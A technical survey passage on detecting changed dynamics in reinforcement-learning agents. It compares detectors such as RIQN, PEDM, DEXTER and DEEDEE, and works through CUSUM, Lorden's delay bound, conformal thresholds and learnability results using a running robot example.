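Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) introduced an early set of tests for changed dynamics and a detector that uses recurrent networks to predict the next observation from all the earlier ones. The main version of the detector, RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), samples from a distribution of possible observations instead of making a single prediction.

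The detector uses five models trained on 10,000 episodes of a trained policy running in the normal environment. At each step of a test episode, it draws eight samples from each model. The score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the actual next observation. CUSUM then accumulates the scores and raises the alarm.

The tests covered seven simulated environments, from a pole on a cart to a four-legged robot. Four of the eight changes affected the sensors by adding noise, setting readings to zero, reporting them on the wrong scale or making them drift slowly. The other four changed the dynamics by adding wind from the left, adding wind from the right, altering gravity, or altering body parts and engine power. Danesh and Fern chose changes that lowered the reward without making the policy fail soon afterwards, because a fall is trivial to detect and an alarm should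 come before it.

Changed dynamics were harder to detect than faulty sensors in every environment. Averaged over four kinds of prediction model, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. The average delay in detecting a change in dynamics was only 5 to 7 steps, but the detectors also raised alarms on 10% to 18% of normal steps. An alarm that went off at random on 10% of steps would have an average delay of only ten steps, so the short delays are less impressive than they look. Danesh and Fern judged the false-alarm rate too high for practical use and thought that lowering it enough would probably require a fundamentally different approach.

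Removing recurrent memory from RIQN lowered its AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and from 0.87 to 0.80 on the four-legged robot. Five models did better than one in all seven environments. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect slow sensor drift, which hardly shows from one step to the next, but did not help detect changed dynamics.

These models do not receive the action. They learn how observations follow one another under a particular policy, so they cannot directly separate an unusual command from an unusual response to an ordinary command. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, added the action. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), works as follows:

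1. Run the trained policy for 50 normal episodes and set aside a tenth of the data.
2. Train five networks on the rest, each on its own random resample. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every variable of the next state.
3. During deployment, draw 200 samples from each network's prediction, which gives 1,000 possible next states.
4. Compute the mean squared error between each sample and the actual next state. The smallest error is the score.
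5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, such as the highest score on the data set aside.

With the smallest error as the score, one good prediction is enough for a step to count as normal. The smallest error worked better than the mean, the median or the maximum. In the running example, suppose all five networks predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the next state is 0, the closest of the 1,000 samples is typically about 0.001 cm away. The gap is about 0.02 cm if the next state is 2.4 cm, and about 1.8 cm if it is 5 cm. The score therefore stays tiny until the outcome leaves the range of the samples. With enough samples, the smallest error would approach zero even for abnormal outcomes. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not observe it with 200 samples per network on tasks with 5 to 23 state variables.

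They tested PEDM on a cart and pole, the half-cheetah and two robot-arm tasks, Pusher and Reacher. At a random time in each episode, they changed the body's mass, scaled or shifted the actions, added noise to the actions, or applied an outside force. These are average AUROCs for the severe changes:

| Detector | Input | Cart and pole | Half-cheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density | State | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
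| Nearest neighbours | State | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | State, action, next state | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RIQN | Past states | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| PEDM | State, action, next state | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

On the cart and pole, the policy compensated for the change, as in the running example, so well that its reward fell by only 2%. The pole stayed in familiar positions, so there was little for the density and nearest-neighbour detectors to detect. PEDM still reached 0.96 because the actions no longer had the effects it predicted. On the half-cheetah, the reward fell by 15%, and a nearest-neighbour search did as well as PEDM.

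The action may explain only part of PEDM's advantage. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, the action adds no information, although a network may learn the dynamics more easily from both. Adding both the action and the next state to the nearest-neighbour detector's input raised its score from 0.49 to 0.65, so that improvement does not isolate the action's contribution either. RIQN's poor scores also warrant some caution, since Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the results Danesh and Fern published for it.

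Another comparison supports the argument that an ensemble can agree on the wrong law. Haider and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.96 on the cart and pole when they compared the 1,000 samples with what actually happened, but only 0.49 when they used the variance of those samples as the score.

For minor changes, such as a 1% change in the factor that multiplies the actions, PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58. This is close to chance, as it should be when a change has practically no effect on the policy's reward. Several other detectors fell far below chance, down to 0.23 on the cart and pole, which means they usually gave normal steps higher scores than changed ones. Haider and colleagues traced this to the start of each episode, when the cart or arm is still moving to the stable position where it then stays. These states are rare in the training data, so density detectors score them as abnormal,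 but they nearly always come before the change, so they count as normal in the test.

### Patterns over several steps

Nasvytis and colleagues objected that predicting one step at a time misses disturbances that are small at each step but persist. A smudge on a camera lens, for instance, causes a run of similar errors rather than random ones. Their detector, DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), takes the last ten steps and computes 794 statistics for each state variable separately, including the number of peaks, the median, several correlations over time and measures of frequency. It uses neither a dynamics model nor the agent's actions.

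An *isolation forest* then scores the features. Its many trees split the training data at random values until each point is separate. A point far from the others usually needs few splits, so a short path through the trees indicates an anomaly. DEXTER trains one forest for each state variable and averages their scores.

Nasvytis and colleagues trained policies in environments with random noise. Partway through each test episode, they made each noise value correlate with the value one or two steps earlier, without changing the noise's magnitude. On a series consisting only of noise, DEXTER reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of correlation, while PEDM reached 0.51 and 0.50. When the noise acted on the state itself, and so changed the dynamics, DEXTER averaged 0.70 and PEDM 0.57. PEDM did better on severe changes in mass, force or action on the cart and pole, scoring between 0.90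 and 1.00, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both methods together.

They also found that DEXTER did better than PEDM at detecting minor changes. That result is doubtful because they report AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger. A detector that scores normal steps above abnormal ones three times out of four has an AUROC of 0.25, but they would report it as 0.75. DEXTER's figures for minor changes on the cart and pole are 0.72 to 0.76. In the comparison by Haider and colleagues, an ordinary isolation forest scored 0.23 on the same kind of test, which would become 0.77 under this rule. DEXTER may therefore be responding to the unusual states at the start of each episode, not to the change.

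The alarm times are a further reason to doubt that DEXTER responds to the change itself, since a detector that did should find larger changes sooner. With CUSUM added, DEXTER took 45 steps on average to raise an alarm after a minor change in the strength of the actions and 50 after a severe one. It took 48 steps to flag a weak force on the pole, but never flagged a strong force within the 200-step episodes.

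Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests but replaced the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the window. The other is the similarity between the last value and the earlier ones:

k = c · exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the last value and each of the others, and c and σ are constants set by the developer. The paper's method computes both features from the most recent window, which has ten steps in the experiments, although the abstract describes them as an episode-wise mean and a similarity to a training summary.

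The running example shows why two such features could complement each other. On concrete, the mean of ten successive states has a standard deviation of 0.32 cm. At b = 0.2 the robot stays on the same side of the line for several steps, so the standard deviation rises to 1.23 cm. But at b = 1.8 the robot's swings to the left and right cancel out, so the mean is typically even closer to zero than on concrete, with a standard deviation of 0.21 cm. This fault shows up in the squared differences instead, with d averaging 18 on concrete, 31 at b = 0.2 and 53 at b = 1.8.

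Aljaafari and colleagues claim that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation than strong alternatives and is on average about 5 points more accurate. The 600-fold figure matches the training times on 45 episodes of Pusher, which were about 2 seconds for DEEDEE and 20 minutes for DEXTER. PEDM took 4 minutes, about 110 times as long as DEEDEE. These times don't include the computation needed to check each new step during operation.

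The second claim refers to AUROC, and the size of the gain depends on the test:

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise on observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise on the state | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Changes in mass, force or action, minor and severe | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| The same on Reacher, severe only | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The figures are averages of the published results for the individual settings. DEEDEE's 5-point gain over DEXTER comes from noisy observations and is larger when the noise acts on the state. For changes in mass, force or action, DEEDEE has no advantage over DEXTER on average, and PEDM is far better at detecting the severe changes on Reacher. On Pusher, DEEDEE's AUROC is between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of ten settings, whether the change is minor or severe. Since Aljaafari and colleagues closely followed Nasvytis and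 colleagues' procedure, their figures may also hide scores below 0.5.

### Eight detectors and nine faults on a lunar lander

These studies used different faults, thresholds and ways of counting. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) ran eight detectors through the same tests on LunarLander, a game in which a simulated spacecraft must land gently. Eight numbers describe the spacecraft's position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground. At each step, the policy can fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing. The same DQN policy, good enough to count as solving the game, flew every episode.

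Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps, then ran 20 flights with each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166, which left 334 steps to detect it. The main results compare the detectors' scores after that point with their scores at the same time steps of a normal flight with the same random seed.

| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
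|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Smallest prediction error, given the action | 0.874 | 0.38 | 272 |
| Window features | Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 0.38 | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity | 0.730 | 0.61 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance among predictions | 0.720 | 0.64 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing its input from a compressed version | 0.705 | 0.67 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average | 0.649 | 0.74 | 109 |
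| Lyapunov | How fast the flight diverges from a similar normal one | 0.539 | 0.74 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation | 0.495 | 0.81 | 146 |

The false-positive rates use a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps. A detector that guessed at random would have a rate of about 0.95 at that threshold. Even PEDM and the window features would, on average across the faults, raise alarms on more than a third of normal steps.

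PEDM leads on average but not for every fault. The next table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each one, along with that detector's delay:

| Fault | Changes the flight itself? | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the readings | No | Window features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | No | Window features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | No | Window features | 0.999 | 0 |
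| "Regime switch" | No | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | No | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine command sticks | Yes | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements scaled up | Yes | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | Yes | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | Yes | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |

In five of the nine tests, Mittag and colleagues recorded a normal flight and altered the observations afterwards. The lander's physics were unchanged, and the policy never received the altered readings. One of these five faults, which they call a regime switch, moves the recorded states away from their usual values and widens their spread. A density detector can easily find such changes, so its score of 0.997 is not evidence that detectors can recognise changed dynamics. Because most of the tests use recording faults, the overall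 averages are also weaker evidence about changed physics than they seem. On the three faults that scale the lander's movements, PEDM's average AUROC is 0.81.

Late readings are the exception among the recording faults because each reading is a plausible state, so density detectors don't flag it. PEDM can use the mismatch between the state and the action, as in the running example, but reaches only 0.697.

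Kernel density detected the stuck engine best because a lander that keeps repeating one command soon reaches states it never visited in normal flight. The method cannot identify the cause, since another fault that drove the lander into the same states would look similar. PEDM receives the action the policy commanded, not the one the lander executed, so it too can detect the fault only from the resulting movement.

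To scale the dynamics, Mittag and colleagues multiplied the change in the state at each step by a constant and wrote the result back into the simulator. PEDM's AUROC rose with the constant, from 0.61 at 1.15 to 0.71 at 1.3, 0.83 at 1.6 and 0.93 at 2.2. The headline figure of 0.927 comes from the 2.2 setting, where the lander's state changes more than twice as much per step as the model predicts. Scaling every variable also makes the lander's position change faster than its recorded velocity implies, which a real change in mass or engine power would not do, so a real change of similar strength might be harder to detect.

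When the scaling applies only while the main engine fires, PEDM's AUROC drops to 0.636. This was meant to be the kind of fault where knowing the action helps most, and PEDM did have the highest AUROC. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because every step after the onset is labelled abnormal, including those on which another engine fires and nothing is wrong. If the main engine fires on 30% of the steps, a detector that recognises all of those but is at chance on the rest has an AUROC of only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. However, the labels do not explain why PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights, since a single main-engine step with a high enough score would have been enough.

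### When the alarm comes late

PEDM has the highest average AUROC and the longest average delay, at 272 steps after the onset out of a maximum of 334. Flights without an alarm count as 334 steps, so the average mixes late alarms with missing ones. Even on the scaled dynamics, where PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.927, the average delay was 297 steps, by which time a lander would usually have landed or crashed.

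The cause is the threshold, because PEDM raises an alarm only if its score exceeds the highest score among the normal steps held out for calibration. After a fault, many scores are higher than those at the same point in a normal flight, which is enough for a high AUROC, but few exceed the calibration maximum. Haider and colleagues had already seen this problem on the half-cheetah, whose long episodes provided more normal steps and so a higher maximum. Using the maximum as the threshold there gave an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.83 for the average normal score.

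On the scaled dynamics, the window features reached an AUROC of 0.899, almost as high as PEDM's, and raised the alarm after 27 steps. But most of the other detectors used a high percentile of their normal scores as the threshold instead of the maximum, so the delays depend on the thresholds as well as the detectors. A fair comparison would require the same false alarm rate for every detector.

How quickly PEDM detects a change depends on the environment. In experiments by Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM with CUSUM flagged every kind of severe change on the cart and pole within three steps on average. On Reacher, the same version took 197 steps to flag a severe change in the strength of the actions, even though PEDM's AUROC was 0.95.

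### When the score follows the clock

Mittag and colleagues also warn about the Lyapunov detector, which finds the normal stretch of flight most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two diverge. Its average AUROC was 0.901 in the usual comparison, between steps before and after a fault began. It fell to 0.539 when they compared the steps after the fault began with the same time steps of a normal flight.

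A detector's score may rise during a flight even if nothing is wrong, because the lander descends, slows down and comes to rest. For example, a detector that outputs only the current step number would have a perfect AUROC of 1 in the usual comparison of steps after the onset with steps before it, because every later step has a higher number. If the steps after the onset were instead compared with the same time steps of a normal flight, its AUROC would be 0.5.

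To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took normal flights and labelled everything from step 166 onwards as abnormal. The Lyapunov detector reached an AUROC of 0.812 without any fault to detect. PEDM and several others scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the same test. With the time steps matched, PEDM's average fell from 0.935 to 0.874, so only a small part of its original score came from differences in time step. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the Lyapunov detector's fall mainly to scores that drift within an episode.

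The warning also applies to earlier results. Danesh and Fern, Haider and colleagues, and Nasvytis and colleagues all compared steps before a change with steps after it in the same episode. They started the changes at random times, which weakens the effect but does not remove it, because the abnormal steps still come later on average. A detector's AUROC can be too high or too low, depending on whether its scores rise or fall during a normal episode. It was too low for the density detectors that fell below chance on the cart and pole.

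Matching the time steps also has a drawback. After a fault the two flights diverge, so at step 300 one lander may still be in the air while the other is already on the ground. The comparison counts that difference as a sign of the fault. This is reasonable for judging whether a detector can tell that something has gone wrong, but not for judging whether it detects a change in the dynamics before the consequences become obvious.

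Results from a single environment prove that these problems can occur, but not how often they occur or whether PEDM would rank first in other environments. All the results come from one trained policy and a state of eight numbers, with no camera images, and Mittag and colleagues present the ranking as a demonstration of their framework, not as a final judgment on the detectors. The size of the clock effect probably also depends on the task. A landing looks very different at its beginning and end, whereas a robot walking at a steady pace repeats the same cycle of movements, so a detector's score should drift less.

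## Setting the alarm: false alarms, delay and guarantees

The simplest alarm rule compares each new score with a threshold and ignores earlier scores. In the running example, a natural score is the size of the *residual*, the difference between the observed next state and the one that a dynamics model with b = 1 predicts. On concrete, the residual is just the noise e. If the noise is normally distributed, a threshold of 3.89 cm gives one false alarm per 10,000 steps. At b = 1.8, where the residual's standard deviation is 1.67 cm, about one residual in 50 exceeds that threshold. A rule that adds up moderately large residuals can respond sooner.

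### Page's cumulative sum

E. S. Page's CUSUM, the running total that several of the detectors above use, is such a rule. In its standard form it adds up log-likelihood ratios instead of anomaly scores. These compare two probability laws, f₀ for observations before the change and f₁ for observations after it:

ℓ(x) = ln f₁(x) − ln f₀(x)

W ← max(0, W + ℓ(x))

The alarm goes off when the total W reaches a threshold h. On average, ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it, so the rule does not need to subtract a normal average or an allowance. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean of noisy data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. The alarm comes 60 steps after the change with h = 2, but lowering h to 1 causes a false alarm at step 112.

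In the running example, a detector for b = 1.8 can use either of two scores. If it considers only the size of each residual r, it compares a normal distribution of variance 2.78 with one of variance 1, which gives ℓ = 0.32r² − 0.51. If it also uses the action a, it can exploit the fact that the residual is now 0.8a + e. The score is then ℓ = 0.8ar − 0.32a², which is positive when the residual is closer to 0.8a than to zero. Here is a short run in which b changes from 1 to 1.8 at step 4:

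| Step | b | Action | Residual | W, size only | W, with actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −1.4 | −1.7 | 0.53 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.30 | 3.47 |
| 7 | 1.8 | −2.0 | −0.9 | 1.05 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.82 | 4.81 |

With a threshold of h = 3, the detector that uses actions raises the alarm at step 6, while the other is still well below the threshold at step 8. But this threshold guarantees an average of only about 20 steps (e³) between false alarms, which is far too few for a working robot.

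### The shortest possible delay

Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how much delay a lower false-alarm rate must cost. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain his result. Let γ be the average number of steps to the first alarm when nothing changes, and let I be the average of ℓ after the change. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new law from the old one, measured in nats per step. When γ is large, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

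ln γ / I

The worst case here covers every possible time of change and every history before it. CUSUM with h = ln γ attains this limit. Lorden's proof uses a test for the new law that has at most a 1/γ chance of ever stopping under the old one. If a new copy of the test starts at every step and the first copy to stop raises the alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ. CUSUM is equivalent to such a collection of tests. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any γ.

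*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the bound to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. In its intuitive explanation of the bound, each observation after the change supplies I nats of evidence on average, and raising the alarm requires ln γ nats.

For one false alarm per 10,000 steps, ln γ is 9.21. At b = 1.8, a detector that uses only the size of the residual gets ½(2.78 − 1 − ln 2.78) = 0.38 nats per step, so the delay is about 9.21/0.38, or 24 steps. If it also uses the action, it gets ½ × 0.8² times the average of a², or 0.89 nats per step, and the delay is about 10 steps. This difference illustrates a theorem in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) that reducing observations to a score can lose information about the change, and that the likelihood ratio is the score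 that keeps all of it.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, false alarms can become much rarer with a modest increase in delay. For one false alarm per million steps, the delays rise to about 37 and 16 steps.

These figures assume that the robot's deviations have settled into their new distribution. Just after the change, a² still averages 1 instead of 2.78. Allowing for this, the average evidence reaches 9.21 nats after about 27 steps when computed from the residual's size, and after about 12 with the action. Lorden also assumed independent observations, but successive states at b = 1.8 are correlated. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the bound still holds for dependent data if the average log-likelihood ratio settles to a constant, which it does here.

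Smaller changes are harder to detect but also do less harm:

| New b | Average cost | Delay, size only | Delay, with actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.04 | no better than random alarms | 442 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 403 | 55 |
| 1.8 | 2.78 | 24 | 10 |

In the top row, the formula gives a delay of about 22,000 steps for the size-only detector, which is longer than the 10,000 steps between false alarms. At b = 2.2 the deviations never settle, and the evidence grows with them. When the detector uses the action, the evidence averages more than 9.21 nats by the fourth step, when the robot is typically only 3 or 4 cm from its line.

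The least realistic assumption is that the new law is known in advance. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it "extremely oversimplified" to assume a single distribution before the change and another after it. Suppose the detector is designed for a change to b = 1.8, but the motor weakens to b = 0.2. The residual is then −0.8a + e, and the score with actions averages −2.67 per step, so W stays near zero and the alarm will probably never sound. The size-only detector would respond as quickly as it does to b = 1.8, because the variance is again 2.78. It is slower than the detector that uses actions when the expected change occurs, but its speed does not depend on the direction of the change.

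A more general solution is to estimate the new law as well. For every possible starting step, the detector finds the b that best fits the data since then. The evidence for a change is

(Σ ar)² / (2 Σ a²)

and the alarm goes off when the largest of these values passes a threshold. The threshold has to be somewhat higher, because searching over b gives the noise more chances to look like a change. Lorden showed, for a broad family of distributions, that a detector of this kind still has a delay of about ln γ / I when γ is large, where I is the information for the change that actually occurred.

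### Detection depends on what the robot does

A single action a provides ½(b − 1)²a² of information about a change in b, so an action of zero provides none, whatever the value of b. A robot resting on its line may therefore pass every check even if its motor has failed.

A policy that copes well with the change can also make it harder to detect. The randomised policy a = −0.6s has a cost of only 1.01 at b = 1.8, but its small corrections supply just 0.12 nats per step. Even with the action, detection takes about 79 steps, compared with 10 for a = −s. Adding small random pushes, with a variance of 0.25, to the robot's corrections would shorten the delay to about 32 steps, but would raise the cost on concrete from 1.19 to 1.49 for as long as the pushes continued. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the physics change and how much harm an undetected change can do.

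### When most alarms are false

Suppose each episode lasts 500 steps and false alarms occur at a steady rate of one per 10,000 steps. About 5% of normal episodes then contain a false alarm. If the detector also catches 95% of shifted episodes, it sounds accurate, but if only one episode in 1,000 is shifted, 100,000 episodes give these results:

| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100 | 95 |
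| Normal | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. An operator who checked each one would soon learn to ignore them. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common shifts are.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% of episodes, or one false alarm per 525,000 steps. By Lorden's formula, this would lengthen the delay at b = 1.8 from 10 to 15 steps with the action, and from 24 to 35 without it. Accumulating evidence across steps keeps the delay this short at such a low false-alarm rate. A rule that tested each residual separately would need a threshold of about 4.8 cm, and only about one residual in 250 would exceed it after the change.

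### Thresholds from normal data

These thresholds come from a known noise distribution, which real robots do not have. *Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from recorded normal scores instead. To allow false alarms in at most a share α of normal cases:

1. Collect n scores from normal cases that played no part in training the detector.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
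4. Raise an alarm if a new score exceeds it.

With 99 scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The method assumes that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new normal score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the old scores and itself. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This probability does not depend on the distribution of the scores or the quality of the model that produced them.

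The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration scores. With 99 scores, the actual rate for a given threshold typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

Steps within an episode are seldom exchangeable. For example, a lander's scores may rise as it descends. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the highest score from each of 99 normal episodes and applying the same procedure to those 99 scores. If the episodes are exchangeable, at most 5% of new normal episodes will then contain an alarm. Some monitors for robot policies also use conformal thresholds.

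The guarantee covers only normal conditions, so a detector that outputs random numbers also satisfies it, though it catches only 5% of the shifted cases. In the running example, a 5% threshold on the size of single residuals catches 24% of steps at b = 1.8 but only 5.5% at b = 1.2, under the same guarantee. A conformal threshold can also be too high to be useful, as it was with PEDM's maximum rule on the lunar lander.

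### A claim to guarantee detection

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim that their detector guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ for a chosen δ. They train five networks to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current state. They then record the reconstruction errors in the training environment and set a threshold that a share δ of them fall below. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold.

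The procedure does not support that claim, because all the recorded errors come from normal transitions and do not determine how often errors after a shift will reach the threshold. With δ = 5%, the threshold lies below 95% of normal errors, so each network would flag 95% of normal transitions on average. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces the false-positive rate to between 75% and 95%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

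The running example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose the detector has one network and its error is the size of the residual. With δ = 5%, the threshold is 0.063 cm. At b = 1.8 the detector flags 97% of transitions, which meets the guarantee, but it already flagged 95% on concrete. If the shift instead makes the ground smoother and cuts the noise to a tenth, the detector flags only 53%, which violates the guarantee. The guarantee would hold for a single network if every shift left the errors at least as large as before, but even then an alarm that went off at random 95% of the time would also meet it.

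The mistake may come from reversing the direction of the score. Conformal prediction often uses a score that is high for ordinary cases, so accepting scores above the 5th percentile keeps 95% of them. Reconstruction error is low for ordinary cases, so the equivalent rule is to accept errors below the 95th percentile.

The detector itself may still be good. When the dynamics of a lunar lander changed, it reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for PEDM and 0.66 for DEXTER in the same experiments. But an AUROC does not show whether a guarantee holds at a particular threshold.

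### Betting against normality

A fixed conformal threshold limits the false-alarm rate for each case, so false alarms are almost certain over thousands of cases. Conformal test martingales instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the idea as gambling against the assumption that nothing has changed.

The p-value of each new score is its rank among all scores so far divided by their number, with some randomisation. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The detector starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a betting function f(p) whose average over that interval is 1. For example, f(p) = 2p increases the capital when scores are unusually high. Four p-values of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.99 raise the capital to 1.8, 3.4, 5.5 and 10.8.

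If nothing has changed, each bet is fair, so the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses to limit false alarms. If the alarm is set to go off when the capital reaches 100, the chance that it ever goes off falsely is at most 1%, however long the robot runs. A long average run length doesn't guarantee this, because, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out, a detector can have one and still be likely to stop early. For instance, a detector that raises a false alarm at step 1 half the time and at step 20,000 otherwise has an average run length of about 10,000.

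The drawback is that the detector's capital shrinks during normal operation. With f(p) = 2p, the logarithm of the capital falls by 0.31 per step on average, because a few large losses outweigh many small gains, and it reaches about −307 after 1,000 normal steps. Each step can add at most 0.69, so if the alarm requires a capital of 100, it would come at least 450 steps after the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of such martingales can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period.

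They start a new bet at every step and combine the results, so that some bets begin close to the change and carry no old losses. If the weights given to these bets add up to at most 1, the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm still holds. If each weight is 1, the method guarantees an average run length instead. With scores learned from the data, the delay approaches Lorden's ln γ / I as the average run length γ grows, even though the detector knows neither distribution in advance. In a simulation with a simpler, fixed score, restarting made detection about 350 times faster when the change came at the latest time tested.

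Two limitations remain. First, scores from after the change join the set that later scores are compared with. If the change comes after 50 normal steps, 91% of that set comes from the new physics 500 steps later, so new scores look ordinary. Second, the method assumes exchangeability, which states in a control loop usually violate. Under the policy a = −0.6s, for example, successive states are correlated even on concrete. The residuals of an accurate dynamics model are independent on concrete, so they are a better input than the states.

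### When detection can be learned

Guaranteeing detection requires assumptions about the shift. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied which assumptions are enough. Their algorithm is trained only on normal data and must later separate normal cases from abnormal ones. They call detection learnable if, with enough training data, the algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best available classifier in every situation under consideration.

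Detection is not learnable if every situation is possible. One obstacle is overlap, where the same observation can occur under both normal and abnormal conditions. The best threshold then depends on how common abnormal cases are, which cannot be estimated from normal data. In the running example, the rule with the fewest errors would flag residuals above 1.26 cm if half of all steps came from b = 1.8, but only those above 4.8 cm if one step in 1,000 did.

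Removing the overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues proved this for classifiers of limited complexity under mild conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to all classifiers, even when the amount of training data needed can vary from one situation to another. Any finite set of normal examples is compatible with infinitely many situations, which differ in which other observations are normal.

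Detection becomes learnable if abnormal cases always lie more than a known distance τ from normal ones. An algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an abnormal case, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the normal region. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks often have favourable properties like this. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

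In the running example, the distributions of single residuals before and after a change in b always overlap, because normally distributed noise can produce any value at any b. Combining steps reduces the overlap. On concrete, 50 steps with a = −s give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.14, which falls to about 0.08 after b changes to 1.8. A threshold of 1.4 on this estimate separates the two conditions almost perfectly. If a developer can assume that b will change by at least some minimum and that the robot will keep making corrections, a long enough window can make both false alarms and missed changes as rare as required. Without a minimum, no fixed window is long enough, because b could always change by too little to detect in that window.

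## Predicting failure in robot policies

An alarm can correctly indicate that the physics has changed and still be useless if the change barely affects how often the robot fails. Suppose the robot in the running example fails whenever it is more than 4 cm from its line. It then fails on about one step in 16,000 at b = 1 and about one in 11,000 at b = 1.2. A detector that uses the robot's actions would still report the change to 1.2 after about 440 steps, but stopping the robot then would prevent almost no failures. At b = 1.8, the robot fails on one step in 61, so the same alarm would be useful.

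Sinha and colleagues argued in 2022 that roboticists should judge unfamiliar conditions by their effect on the competence of the whole robot, not on one learned component in isolation. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *SAFE* about robots that take instructions in words. People will often give such a robot tasks that were not in its training, and a monitor that equates novelty with failure would raise an alarm each time, even if the robot succeeded. It could also miss failures in familiar conditions, such as the robot dropping a familiar cup.

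Novelty monitors still have a practical advantage because they can learn from successful runs alone. A monitor that learns what failure looks like needs examples of failure, and a good policy rarely fails. Gu and colleagues left one simulated task out of their tests because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. Collecting 30 failures at that rate would take about 1,500 runs, and on a real robot each failure might break something.

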